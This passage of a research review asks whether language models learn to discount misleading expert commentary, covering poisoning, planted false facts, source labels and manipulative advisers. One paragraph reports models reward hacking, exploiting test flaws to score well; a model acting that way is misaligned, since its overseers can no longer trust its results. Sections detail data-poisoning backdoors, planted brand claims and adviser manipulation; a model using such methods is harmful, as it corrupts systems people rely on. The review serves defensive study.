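Krestnikov ran further experiments on models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts. The last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined which amount, so a model could learn the pattern. For example, if a last digit of 3 always meant adding 7, the wrong answer to 23 × 14 would be 329 instead of 322.

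The correct answer's share of the total was 43% to 45% at all five sizes. When the wrong answers were random, it was 54% to 57%, and with a single false rule it stayed within about one percentage point of 50%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which was harder to learn, the share was 48% to 49%. When the choice depended on all the numbers in a way the models never learned, the share was 53% to 56%, similar to the result with random errors.

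So the models seem to have favored the truth because they couldn't predict the errors. The result for learnable errors is harder to interpret, because the correct answer was still more probable than the false answer the pattern selected. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer got 43% of the total probability, the selected false answer roughly a quarter, and the other false answers the remaining third. The models may have leaned towards the false system, or they may just have been less sure of the multiplication. The saved results don't show which, and Krestnikov deleted the models after testing them.

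### What carries over to expert commentary

Some misleading commentary is predictable. If a bank praises every company that hires it, a model can use a client's name to predict that the bank's next report on that client will be favourable. This pattern might also help the model learn to distrust the bank, but only if it learns something about the source as well as the claim.

The algebra experiments also suggest that repetition matters more when false claims agree. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on four different random errors for every correct solution. The correct solution made up only 20% of the answers, but the models gave it 36% of the probability. In a separate test, 3.5-million-parameter models trained on solutions that followed a false rule ranked the false answer higher in 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions were false, and in 72% when 60% were. The two tests used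 different models and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, if four out of five analysts are wrong, they should do less damage when their errors differ than when they all tell the same false story. Copied articles can make one analyst's story look like the view of four.

One test on ordinary prose gave a similar result. Krestnikov replaced the names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, always swapping a given name for the same substitute. Models then ranked the true paragraph above the altered one in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out the consistent substitutions. A matching test with random substitutions could not be interpreted because there were too many possible false paragraphs to count.

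The experiments differ from real training. The models were far smaller than the ones companies sell, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those. Half the solutions in the main experiments were false, which is probably much more than the share of commentary that is misleading in most fields. Real training data may also contain evidence against a falsehood. A corpus with a hundred favorable reports on a company may include its accounts and news of its bankruptcy, whereas the false algebra usually had nothing to contradict it. The experiments are also a poor guide to half-truths, which a model can learn word for word without learning anything false.

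People can also make matching false claims without being dishonest. Some reports mistakenly blamed North Korea for the Olympic Destroyer malware, and training a model to predict text treats those reports the same way as a coordinated lie.

### How much false text it takes

A small amount of text can teach a model something new. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

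The documents trained the model to respond automatically to a phrase that nothing else in the corpus explained, so no other text counteracted them. Everything else people write about a well-known company can counteract a false claim about it, so this finding does not mean that 250 misleading articles can change what a model learns about the company. In a similar experiment, further training on clean text also gradually weakened the effect.

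Experiments with one-sided claims about products come closer to commercial commentary. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, mixed claims such as "Citroen is the better brand for rural driving" into ordinary training text. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the brand names swapped. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without planted claims favoured the promoted brand 52.5% of the time. The figure rose to 63.7% when planted claims made up one in every 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and to 71.5% when they made up one in 1,000.

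For a model of that size, one token in 100,000 is about half a million tokens. Most of the effect disappeared after Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations and safety examples, which contained no planted claims, and only 2 to 3 percentage points remained. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose, and the two largest kept less than 15%. An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), also found that planted comparisons still biased models' answers after this kind of training. A lasting bias of 2 or 3 points would be hard for one user to notice, but it could be worth money to a company if millions of people asked which brand to buy.

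Earlier training gives a model some protection against contradictory text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) took models that already answered correctly about basic facts, such as the capital of France, and continued training them on a mixture of true and false versions of those facts. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the versions were false, 27% to 33% when 50% were false, and more than 55% when 90% or more were false.

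The protection at 50% was weaker than it looks. Typically a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version, so the correct answer was not much more common than the false one. The models also tended to change their answers suddenly after giving the same ones for a long time, so a developer who checked a model halfway through an update could find nothing wrong shortly before its answer changed.

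### How firmly models hold implanted facts

Replacing one fact with another in a finished model takes more documents than Souly and colleagues needed. Slocum and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model usually began to accept a false fact after fine-tuning on between 2,000 and 10,000 synthetic documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Implausible claims needed more documents. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new documents.

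A major political or financial story can easily generate thousands of articles, but an ordinary share recommendation can't. The comparison is also imperfect because Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the false claim and made up half the text in a short final round of training. In pretraining, the same number of articles would be scattered among billions of others, some of which might contradict them.

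Agreement between the documents mattered more than how realistic they looked. Slocum and colleagues started with crude documents, some with placeholders instead of names. Making them more consistent with the false story, or more direct in stating it, helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference, although models may learn about sources in other settings.

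When the documents all resembled one another, the model could repeat the false fact but was less likely to reason from it when answering indirect questions. A false story that appears in a research note, a newspaper interview and a textbook may therefore influence a model's reasoning more than one press release reprinted many times.

False facts were often hard to remove once a model had learned them. Slocum and colleagues told models, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to answer from first principles, but this only slightly reduced their acceptance of the false fact. In debates, the models often defended it with supporting details from the synthetic documents. Letting a model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

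Models were less consistent about claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect implanted falsehoods in a smaller model. The probes detected most of them, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about other recent events. Expert commentary is full of plausible claims about recent events, so a model's internal activity may not distinguish the false ones from the true ones.

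More recent work suggests that a belief can pass these tests and still be shallow. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets full marks by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated situations. Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehaviour, so Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

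The documents seemed to work, since the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. When Jose and Stastny instead used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, a connection the model did not already have, later training led the model to express those opinions, as intended. Training on documents may therefore be more effective at creating new associations than at overturning old ones, which would make commentary on unfamiliar companies or conflicts more influential than commentary on familiar ones.

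*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The documents changed the models' sentiment in answers to direct questions about these subjects, but not their behaviour on practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations carried over to practical tasks more readily. Slocum and colleagues' false facts, however, did affect practical tasks, including the code that models wrote. One-sided articles about a company might therefore change a model's answers about it and leave its other work unchanged, but the evidence is too mixed to count on that.

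## Can a model learn during training which sources to discount?

Models have learned to discount unreliable sources in small, artificial experiments. After training on an unreliable source together with evidence against it, they learned less from that source's later statements. But the evidence against a source was always other text in the training data, so a model may learn to favor sources that agree with the majority. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether models learn to discount real experts.

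Without a source marker, a model has little basis for favoring one conflicting claim over another. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four models fine-tuned on pairs of conflicting facts. Each model gave the two versions nearly equal probabilities, such as 43% and 41% for GPT-2 XL.

### Random tags and renamed people

Krasheninnikov and colleagues were the first to show clearly that a source's track record can change what a model learns from it. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about 4,000 famous people, most of them referred to by random aliases. Short documents called definitions linked an alias to a name. Each definition also carried one of two tags, random strings that represented two sources. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias.

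In the first stage, the model also trained on questions and answers about the aliases. If a definition with the reliable tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers matched it and described xyz as a queen. If a definition with the unreliable tag identified abc as Socrates, the answers described someone else. The definitions and answers were in separate documents, so the model had to connect them. Each tag had about 1,000 definitions, and each alias had five training questions. The model trained on the whole set 20 times.

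In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, some with each tag, with no questions that could confirm or contradict them. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

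The model predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training, but it made more use of one source than the other. A developer who measured only how well a model predicts an analyst's reports would therefore not find out whether the model believes them.

The effect first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Smaller models may know too little about Socrates to recognise that an answer doesn't fit him. A far smaller model, trained from scratch on a game about numbers, showed a weak version of the effect, so size may matter less when the task needs no outside knowledge.

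### When the trusted source is wrong

In the main experiment, definitions with one tag were always right and those with the other were always wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried less consistent tags. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and absorbed the definitions that fitted the answers in its training data. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the answers contradicted the former and supported the latter.

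This result matters most for misleading commentary because an expert who is honest until lying benefits them will have the record of a mostly reliable source, and the model treated such a source's claims as true even when they were false. It also gave too little weight to true statements from a source with a bad record, such as a short seller who has misled readers before but is right about a fraud.

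Trusting a source with a good record makes a reader right more often, but the reader can still lose overall if the false claims do enough damage. Suppose an expert makes 100 claims, of which 95 are true. A reader who can't check them individually will be right most often by accepting them all. But if each true claim is worth $1 and each false one costs $50, the reader gains $95 and loses $250. Pretraining doesn't account for these stakes, because a wrong prediction about a trivial claim counts as much as one about an important claim.

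The experiment may exaggerate how well a trusted source's errors persist. The answers could show that xyz was not Cleopatra, but no document identified who xyz really was. In the main experiment, the model never named the person the answers described when the definition was false. Real corpora sometimes contain an explicit correction, which should be easier to learn from than a set of clues.

### A new name

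Krasheninnikov and colleagues also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this. When they combined the two training stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

If the first result held for real commentary, a discredited author could get a model to rely on their claims again by publishing under a new name. Companies already rename themselves and anonymous commentators open new accounts, often for innocent reasons. One odd result in an artificial experiment is weak evidence that changing names would work, but it is a reason to test how models treat unknown sources as well as known ones.

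### Does the model remember who said it?

A model might discount a source while learning from it, or it might learn everything and check the source when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. After the first stage, they compared how a new definition and correct answers about the same alias each shifted the model's parameters. The directions of the two shifts matched more closely when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. Learning a definition with the reliable tag therefore also helped the model with the answers.

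They also trained a probe on the model's internal activity while it answered a question. The probe could not identify which tag had introduced the alias, so the model probably wasn't using the tag at that point. But the probe succeeded when the researchers put the alias before the tag in each definition. The explanation remains incomplete, and a different measure of the shifts did not show the same pattern.

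If larger models also discount sources only during training, they may retain a claim but not who made it. A user who asked a chatbot which analyst a claim came from could then get a plausible guess.

### Learning to side with the majority

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, in *Taken out of context* (2023). They invented 60 chatbots and two publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the publications. For the other 20, it contained only the two conflicting reports.

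When the unsourced descriptions always agreed with TechNews, the model repeated TechNews's version for 98% of the other chatbots. That share was 100% when TechNews was right on 90% of the 40 chatbots, 92% when it was right on 75%, and 60% when it was right on 50% and neither publication was more reliable.

So the model's answers were more one-sided than the evidence. Choosing the better source every time gets the most answers right, but a user who saw only those answers would not know that the source was wrong one time in four. The test also measured only whether the model could recall a description. Berglund and colleagues got inconclusive results when they tested whether it would act on the more reliable source's description.

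Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found a similar effect with a 7-billion-parameter model and biographies of imaginary people. Two groups of invented newspapers gave conflicting details about each person. For some people, the researchers added biographies that cited no newspaper and agreed with one group or the other. When these extra biographies supported both groups equally, the model had no clear preference. When nine out of ten supported one group, the model also favoured that group's claims about people for whom it had no other evidence.

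None of these people existed, so neither group was telling the truth. The model could only have learned which newspapers agreed with most of the other documents. Suppose nine analysts praise a failing company because their banks want its business, and one warns that it will collapse. Until the corpus includes news of the collapse, a model that learns this way will treat the nine as reliable and the one as unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings can appear to support one another and teach models to trust the wrong sources.

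The model in Li and colleagues' experiment could learn fairly subtle markers, such as whether an issue of one imaginary publication was numbered above or below 1,000. But its preference took about ten passes through the data to develop fully, and commercial pretraining repeats most documents far less often. When the newspaper's name came at the end of the biography, the model's internal activity did not separate the two groups. A model reads from beginning to end, so a name at the end can't affect how it processes the claims before it.

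Models also bring existing preferences to new text. With no evidence about who was right, the same model favoured a newspaper-style biography over a conflicting novel-style one in 64% of comparisons, and over a social media post in 61%. It also favoured correct spelling over poor spelling. *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues that models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial style, because developers train them on text without information about its origin. Relying on style would favour misleading reports from banks and think tanks, because those reports are usually well edited.

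Li and colleagues reversed the preference for newspapers over novels by making the novel-style biographies agree with most of the other data. A model that has learned to trust polished writing can therefore unlearn that trust if its training data often shows such writing to be wrong.

Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models and found no such role for the institutions that the documents cited, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some of the effects. One possible reason is that the documents all supported the same false claim, so the model never saw one source contradict another.

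### Web addresses as source markers

Developers could mark the source of each training document by putting its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simplified version. An eighth of their training text was useful biographies, each of which the model saw 100 times. The rest was junk biographies, which the model rarely saw more than once. The junk cut the useful knowledge the model stored by up to a factor of 20. When they put a special symbol before each useful biography, the loss fell to about a factor of two, and with both the symbol and 300 exposures to each useful biography, it disappeared.

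The model learned that documents with the symbol were worth remembering, though nobody told it what the symbol meant. But the junk was worthless because its claims were rarely repeated, not because they were false. A lie that many websites repeat would look useful by this measure. When Allen-Zhu and Li used junk that repeated the same facts many times, it did not slow the learning of useful facts.

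In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web text, putting each document's domain before it for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way needed a third less data to match the average test score of an ordinary model. Replacing each domain with a meaningless code worked just as well, so the benefit came from showing which documents shared a source rather than from the domain names themselves.

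Gao and colleagues also put web addresses before test questions. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia website, 53.6% with 4chan's and 54.7% with no address. The model had evidently linked each address with a different kind of text. But a model that gives worse answers after 4chan's address may just be imitating 4chan. To show that it discounts 4chan, researchers would need to ask it ordinary questions about claims that appeared only there. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn faster because it gives priority to useful sources, or because it organises its knowledge better without judging the sources' quality.

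Later work has mostly confirmed that specific source markers speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that more detailed quality scores did help. *MAPLE* (2026), which used news from different places, reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping source information during pretraining. These results concern learning speed and general performance, so they are only indirect evidence about trust.

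Some evidence suggests that models have learned the reputations of real publishers. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text give eight news outlets different levels of credibility, roughly in line with ratings by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The models could have learned this from the outlets' mistakes, or from people saying which outlets they trust. Learning from what people say would teach a model little about an expert whose reputation is undeserved.

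### What the experiments provide that real commentary often lacks

In these experiments, each source had a stable marker that came before its claims. Other documents showed whether those claims were right, and there were enough claims and documents for the model to learn a pattern. Berglund and colleagues needed only 40 chatbots, but their sources usually differed widely in reliability. Real experts are much harder to tell apart, because an occasional liar may be wrong only slightly more often than an honest analyst.

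Share ratings come closest to meeting these conditions. Reports name the analyst and the bank, and later prices and earnings show how the company did. But a corpus may contain the report without the prices, or keep the prices in a table that the model never connects with the report. A rating can also turn out well even if the analyst didn't believe it, so a model that checked Blodget's insincere GoTo rating against the later price would have trusted him more.

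A bank's name isn't enough to tell a model what to discount, because a bank may be candid about most companies and flatter the few whose shares it sells. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that the same analysts could issue inflated ratings and sober earnings forecasts. A model would have to learn which kinds of claims to distrust about which kinds of clients. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) discusses this problem in the Learn2Discern benchmark and treats it as a central weakness of giving each source a single reliability rating. The benchmark also separates misjudging a source from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgment.

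Computer security is more mixed. If a company reports a flaw in a program, other researchers can often reproduce it, and the program's makers may publish a fix. Claims about who carried out an attack are harder to settle. In the Olympic Destroyer case, charges came more than two and a half years after the attack. And a model that learned from the early mistakes would have blamed the analysts who were fooled rather than the attackers who forged the evidence, because the documents carried the analysts' names. Similarly, a model that learned to distrust whoever was named on the Dual EC standard might have distrusted NIST rather than the NSA.

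Geopolitical commentary probably meets the conditions least often. Think tanks and governments have stable names, but wars and changes of leadership are rare, and experts can predict them vaguely enough to be right whatever happens. Some outcomes become clear only when archives open. A model trained before the East German military documents came to light would have had much less reason to doubt the Soviet pledge on nuclear weapons. More specific predictions, such as that a named country will hold an election by a certain date, are easier to check.

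In all three fields, successful deception also removes the evidence a model would need to learn to discount the source. If nobody discovers a lie, other authors repeat it and the liar's record improves.

### Keeping the author, date and declared interest

Developers could record more about each document than its web address. A large financial website publishes thousands of authors, only some of whom have conflicts of interest, and they all share its domain. An author's name would let a model connect one person's claims over many years. Dates would show whether a forecast came before the event and whether an author had become less reliable. MAPLE recommends trying publication dates and types of source. A declared interest, such as "the author's bank sold this company's shares", could help a model learn a pattern that holds across many authors, including ones it has rarely seen.

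Developers would probably need to put information about the source at the beginning of each document. Banks commonly print their disclosures at the end of a research report, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, naming the source at the end didn't help. The labels would also need to be specific. In Gao and colleagues' study, a label that gave only the end of the web address, such as "org", worked less well than the full domain. Labelling only the most common domains also worked less well than labelling them all, which is weak evidence that labels could help even with authors who publish little.

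The most useful disclosures are often missing, as with the think tanks that name no donors. If dishonest authors leave out their interests and honest ones declare them, a model could learn to distrust the honest ones. Developers could reduce this problem by adding information from court records and company filings, but these records cover only some conflicts of interest and often appear years later.

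Labels can also make a model worse at judging unlabelled text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences from artificial languages, with or without labels that revealed some of the grammar rules behind each sequence. They then had the models complete new, unlabelled sequences. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels completed the sequence grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained with three labels. Given 25 symbols, the figures were 82% and 88%. The model trained with labels needed more text to work out which rules applied. A chatbot trained with author labels might similarly struggle to recognise a biased source from a short, unsigned quotation.

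People can forge labels too. Gao and colleagues improved their model's test scores with a web address they made up, factquizmaster.com, so a convincing label can change a model's behaviour even when the source it names doesn't exist. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that three models trained with the invented word "Florp" as a cue followed that cue at least 98% of the time when tested. The paper also withdraws an earlier finding that a reward label could override a label marking the correct answer, because attempts to reproduce it failed.

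Labelling a source unreliable doesn't guarantee that a model will discount it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models still moved towards advice described as 0% reliable. Developers who add labels would therefore need to test how a model responds to them, preferably using claims whose authors' private views later became public, as Blodget's did.

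## Do models discount an expert's advice when they can see the motive?

Models often discount an expert's advice when the prompt makes clear who is giving it and what that person stands to gain. They do so much less reliably when they have to infer the motive from ordinary text, and they seldom treat advice as hostile unless the text gives a reason to. The evidence comes from games, advertisements and staged advice, not from real commentary written to mislead rivals. It covers how models use advice they read while answering, not what they learn about sources in training.

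### Advice and overheard answers

An answer that a competitor volunteers deserves less trust than one the listener secretly observes, if the competitor would gain from the listener's mistake. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models make this distinction. Two players looked at pictures of circles and worked out how many more were blue than yellow. Player 2's pictures were harder to read but had the same answers. After guessing, Player 2 either received advice from Player 1, who was free to lie, or "spied" on Player 1's actual answer. Player 2 could then revise the guess.

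GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both sides of the game. Both players earned $1 whenever either was right under cooperative payoffs, while only the player with more right answers earned anything under competitive payoffs. Both models moved further towards an answer they had spied than towards advice, and further under cooperative payoffs than under competitive ones. The payoffs affected the models more than they had affected people in an earlier version of the game.

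Asking the models to reason step by step made them rely more on Player 1's number. In three of four cases, they moved over 60% of the way towards it. People moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards a spied answer.

### How much a rational listener should discount

To judge whether models discount by sensible amounts, Wu and colleagues used a formula that Kerem Oktar, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths had developed for a rational listener. It starts with what the speaker wants:

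*R*(*a*) = λ × *L*(*a*) + (1 − λ) × *S*(*a*)

Here *a* is an action the listener might take, such as signing up for a credit card. *L* is the listener's reward, *S* is the speaker's reward, and *R* is the mixture of the two that the speaker cares about. λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for completely selfish to 1 for completely selfless.

The speaker then chooses what to say by predicting how a listener who takes words literally would react:

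P(*u*) ∝ exp[β × Σ *R*(*a*) × π(*a* | *u*)]

The message is *u*, and π(*a* | *u*) is the chance that the literal listener takes action *a* after hearing it. The sum is over all the listener's possible actions. A higher β means the speaker more consistently picks the message with the best expected result.

The rational listener works backwards from the message with Bayes' rule:

P(*L* | *u*) ∝ P(*u* | *L*, *S*, λ) × P(*L*) × P(*S*) × P(λ)

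If the listener doesn't know the speaker's reward or benevolence, the calculation averages over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. As with the "buy" ratings in the earlier example, a recommendation is stronger evidence that a product is good if the speaker would seldom have recommended a bad one.

In an invented example, a credit card is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the listener, and declining it is worth 0 to everyone. The speaker can say "get it" or "skip it", λ is 0.5 and β is 4. With no referral bonus, the speaker recommends 88% of good cards and 12% of bad ones, so a recommended card has an 88% chance of being good. With a bonus worth 1 to the speaker, they recommend 98% of good cards and 50% of bad ones, and the chance that a recommended card is good falls to 66%. With a bonus worth 3, they recommend nearly every card, so the listener learns almost nothing.

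The adviser's benevolence can offset the bonus. If λ is 0.9, as it might be for a close friend, a card recommended for a bonus worth 1 still has a 96% chance of being good.

### Recommendations with a known bonus

In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues told models what each speaker would gain. A romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger recommended a credit card in return for a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. In two similar scenarios, the speakers were doctors paid by a drug company and estate agents on commission. The models rated each recommended product, how much the speaker cared about the listener, and how much the speaker would value the money. Wu and colleagues put the last two ratings into the formula and compared its predictions with the product ratings.

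They measured the match as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The four large models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had average correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the formula and 0.92 to 0.94 with people's judgements. Three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did worse, at 0.33 to 0.72 with the formula and 0.64 to 0.86 with people.

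All three reasoning models matched the formula less well when they advised a user who had received the recommendation than when they received it themselves. DeepSeek-R1's correlation dropped from 0.79 to −0.14, so its ratings no longer followed the speaker's motives. This is worrying because users often ask chatbots what to make of someone else's advice.

A model can have a high correlation and still discount too little, because rating every product 20 points too high would not change its correlation. The formula also used each model's own ratings of the speakers, so the test measures whether a model's judgements are consistent, not whether it is right about whom to trust.

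The models are also old, dating from 2024 and early 2025, and the three reasoning models were among the first of their kind. The result is a reason to test current reasoning models, but not good evidence that they have the same weakness.

### Real advertisements

Wu and colleagues then tried 300 randomly chosen sponsor messages from YouTube videos. They removed the brand names, so that the models could not rely on prior information about the products, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B for the same kinds of rating. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the formula ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

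A reminder helped somewhat. Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlation rose in all 12 combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in eight. GPT-4o had the largest improvement, from −0.01 to 0.31. Two other reminders, about the speaker's goals and about possible bias, generally helped GPT-4o less.

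Even with the reminder, models matched the formula better on short messages than on long ones. In one setup, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the messages and about zero for the longest quarter. Wu and colleagues suggest that other details distract the models from the motive. If so, a model could easily overlook a conflict of interest in a long research report, especially if the bank discloses it on the last page.

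However, the low correlations don't prove that the models believed the advertisements. Every channel had a sponsor, and the messages did not include the amount the sponsor paid, so the speakers' motives probably varied less than in the credit card scenarios. Less variation tends to lower a correlation even if a model is equally careful. The messages also described the products, and a sensible reader would use those descriptions, which the formula doesn't account for.

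### Advisers who want the model to fail

A hostile adviser can do much more damage than a sponsor. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models three tasks in which a bad choice could be harmful. The models had to find a safe video game download among websites that included real malware pages, pick the best of four second-hand listings, one of which was a scam, and choose which of four proposed code changes would fix a security flaw.

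Another model, GPT-5, wrote the advice. Robinson and colleagues told GPT-5 the right answer and instructed it either to help the model taking the advice or to steer that model away from the best choice. The model taking the advice knew only that the advice came from an outside adviser, so it had to judge the adviser's motive from the advice and the task.

Without advice, the six models succeeded 71% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it by about 41 percentage points, to 31%. Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate fell the least, by 28 points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell the most, by 48. With malicious advice, the models found the best listing 22% of the time, slightly less often than if they had picked at random.

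The results for individual models are based on few tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero on the website task, which had four versions, but only from 70% to 60% on the coding task, which had ten. Being good at a task did not reliably protect a model from bad advice about it.

The advice could mislead through emphasis rather than false statements. In one example, a 1969 convertible was on sale for about half the price of similar cars, which the model could see in the listing. The malicious adviser presented this as a huge saving, while the helpful adviser said the price was so low that it called for extra caution.

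Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (defeats the purpose of the task) to 1 (the best possible action). Actions recommended by malicious advisers averaged −0.47, and those recommended by helpful advisers averaged 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could usually evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser instead.

This is plausible, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave malicious suggestions an average rating of only −0.17, so it may have rated quite a few of them as neutral or good.

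These tasks could overstate the danger of expert commentary, because the adviser knew the right answer and tailored its message to one reader's situation, which someone writing a published report can't do. They could also understate it, because the models could see the listings and code, while someone who reads an essay about a foreign government's plans often has no comparable evidence to check.

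### Judging the action without reading the argument

Robinson and colleagues built what they call a vigilance harness, a program that keeps the adviser's arguments away from the model's decision. It sends the model three separate queries. The first asks the model to extract the action the adviser recommends. The second asks it to rate that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the adviser's message. The third asks what it would do with no advice.

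The harness treats the value, *v*, as evidence about the adviser. It sets the likelihood that a helpful adviser would suggest the action at (1 + *v*)/2, and the likelihood that a malicious one would at (1 − *v*)/2. Bayes' rule then gives an updated probability that the adviser is helpful. The harness moves its running estimate, λ, part of the way towards that probability, and further when *v* is far from zero. If the adviser's choice differs from the model's own, the harness follows the adviser only when λ is higher than τ (tau), an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

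Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and τ is 0.7. An action valued at −0.6 gives a probability of 0.2 that the adviser is helpful. With the step size that Robinson and colleagues used, λ falls to 0.41, and the harness does not follow the advice. An action valued at 0.8 raises λ to 0.66, which is still too low for the harness to follow the advice. On the first decision, the harness would follow only advice valued above about 0.89.

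The harness was therefore good at resisting malicious advice but lost most of the benefit of helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues compared it with a simple warning in the prompt that the recommendation could be "helpful or manipulative". These are the average success rates, compared with 71% for models without an adviser:

| Protection | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 91% |
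| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Harness, τ set to the model's own success rate | 67% | 74% |
| Harness, τ set to 0.5 | 53% | 76% |

With τ set to the model's own success rate, the harness recovered 36 of the 41 points lost to malicious advice. But it also cut the gain from helpful advice, compared with working alone, from 20 points to 3. The warning recovered about half as much as the harness and removed almost as much of the gain from helpful advice. On the coding task, the warning barely changed the losses from malicious advice.

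A lower τ worked better in some cases. At 0.5, the harness follows any first suggestion to which the model assigns a positive value. On the coding task, this setting gave a success rate of 55% with malicious advice, up from 41% without protection, and 100% with helpful advice.

On these averages, the harness with the higher τ does better than no protection only if more than about 32% of advisers are malicious, and the warning only if more than about 46% are. Misleading commentary is probably rarer than either threshold in most fields. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a reader might accept many small losses to avoid a disastrous one.

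### Spotting a flaw and trusting the source anyway

Other research has found that models can recognise a problem with a source and still rely on it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source sometimes supported its figure with impossible statistics. For example, in a study of 2,400 customers, it gave a retention rate with a margin of error more than 50 times too small.

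When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, though, the source was almost as influential with impossible statistics as with valid ones. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "something seems off" about an analyst's figure of 49%, when the other sources said around 82%, but it still settled on 52% to 55%.

Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check whether each source's statistics were consistent. They conclude that such instructions produce general scepticism rather than discernment, because the models also trusted valid statistics less. This describes Sonnet 4.5 well, since its reliance on a source (from 0 for following the other sources to 1 for following that source) fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was more selective, with falls of 0.24 for impossible statistics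 and 0.05 for valid ones.

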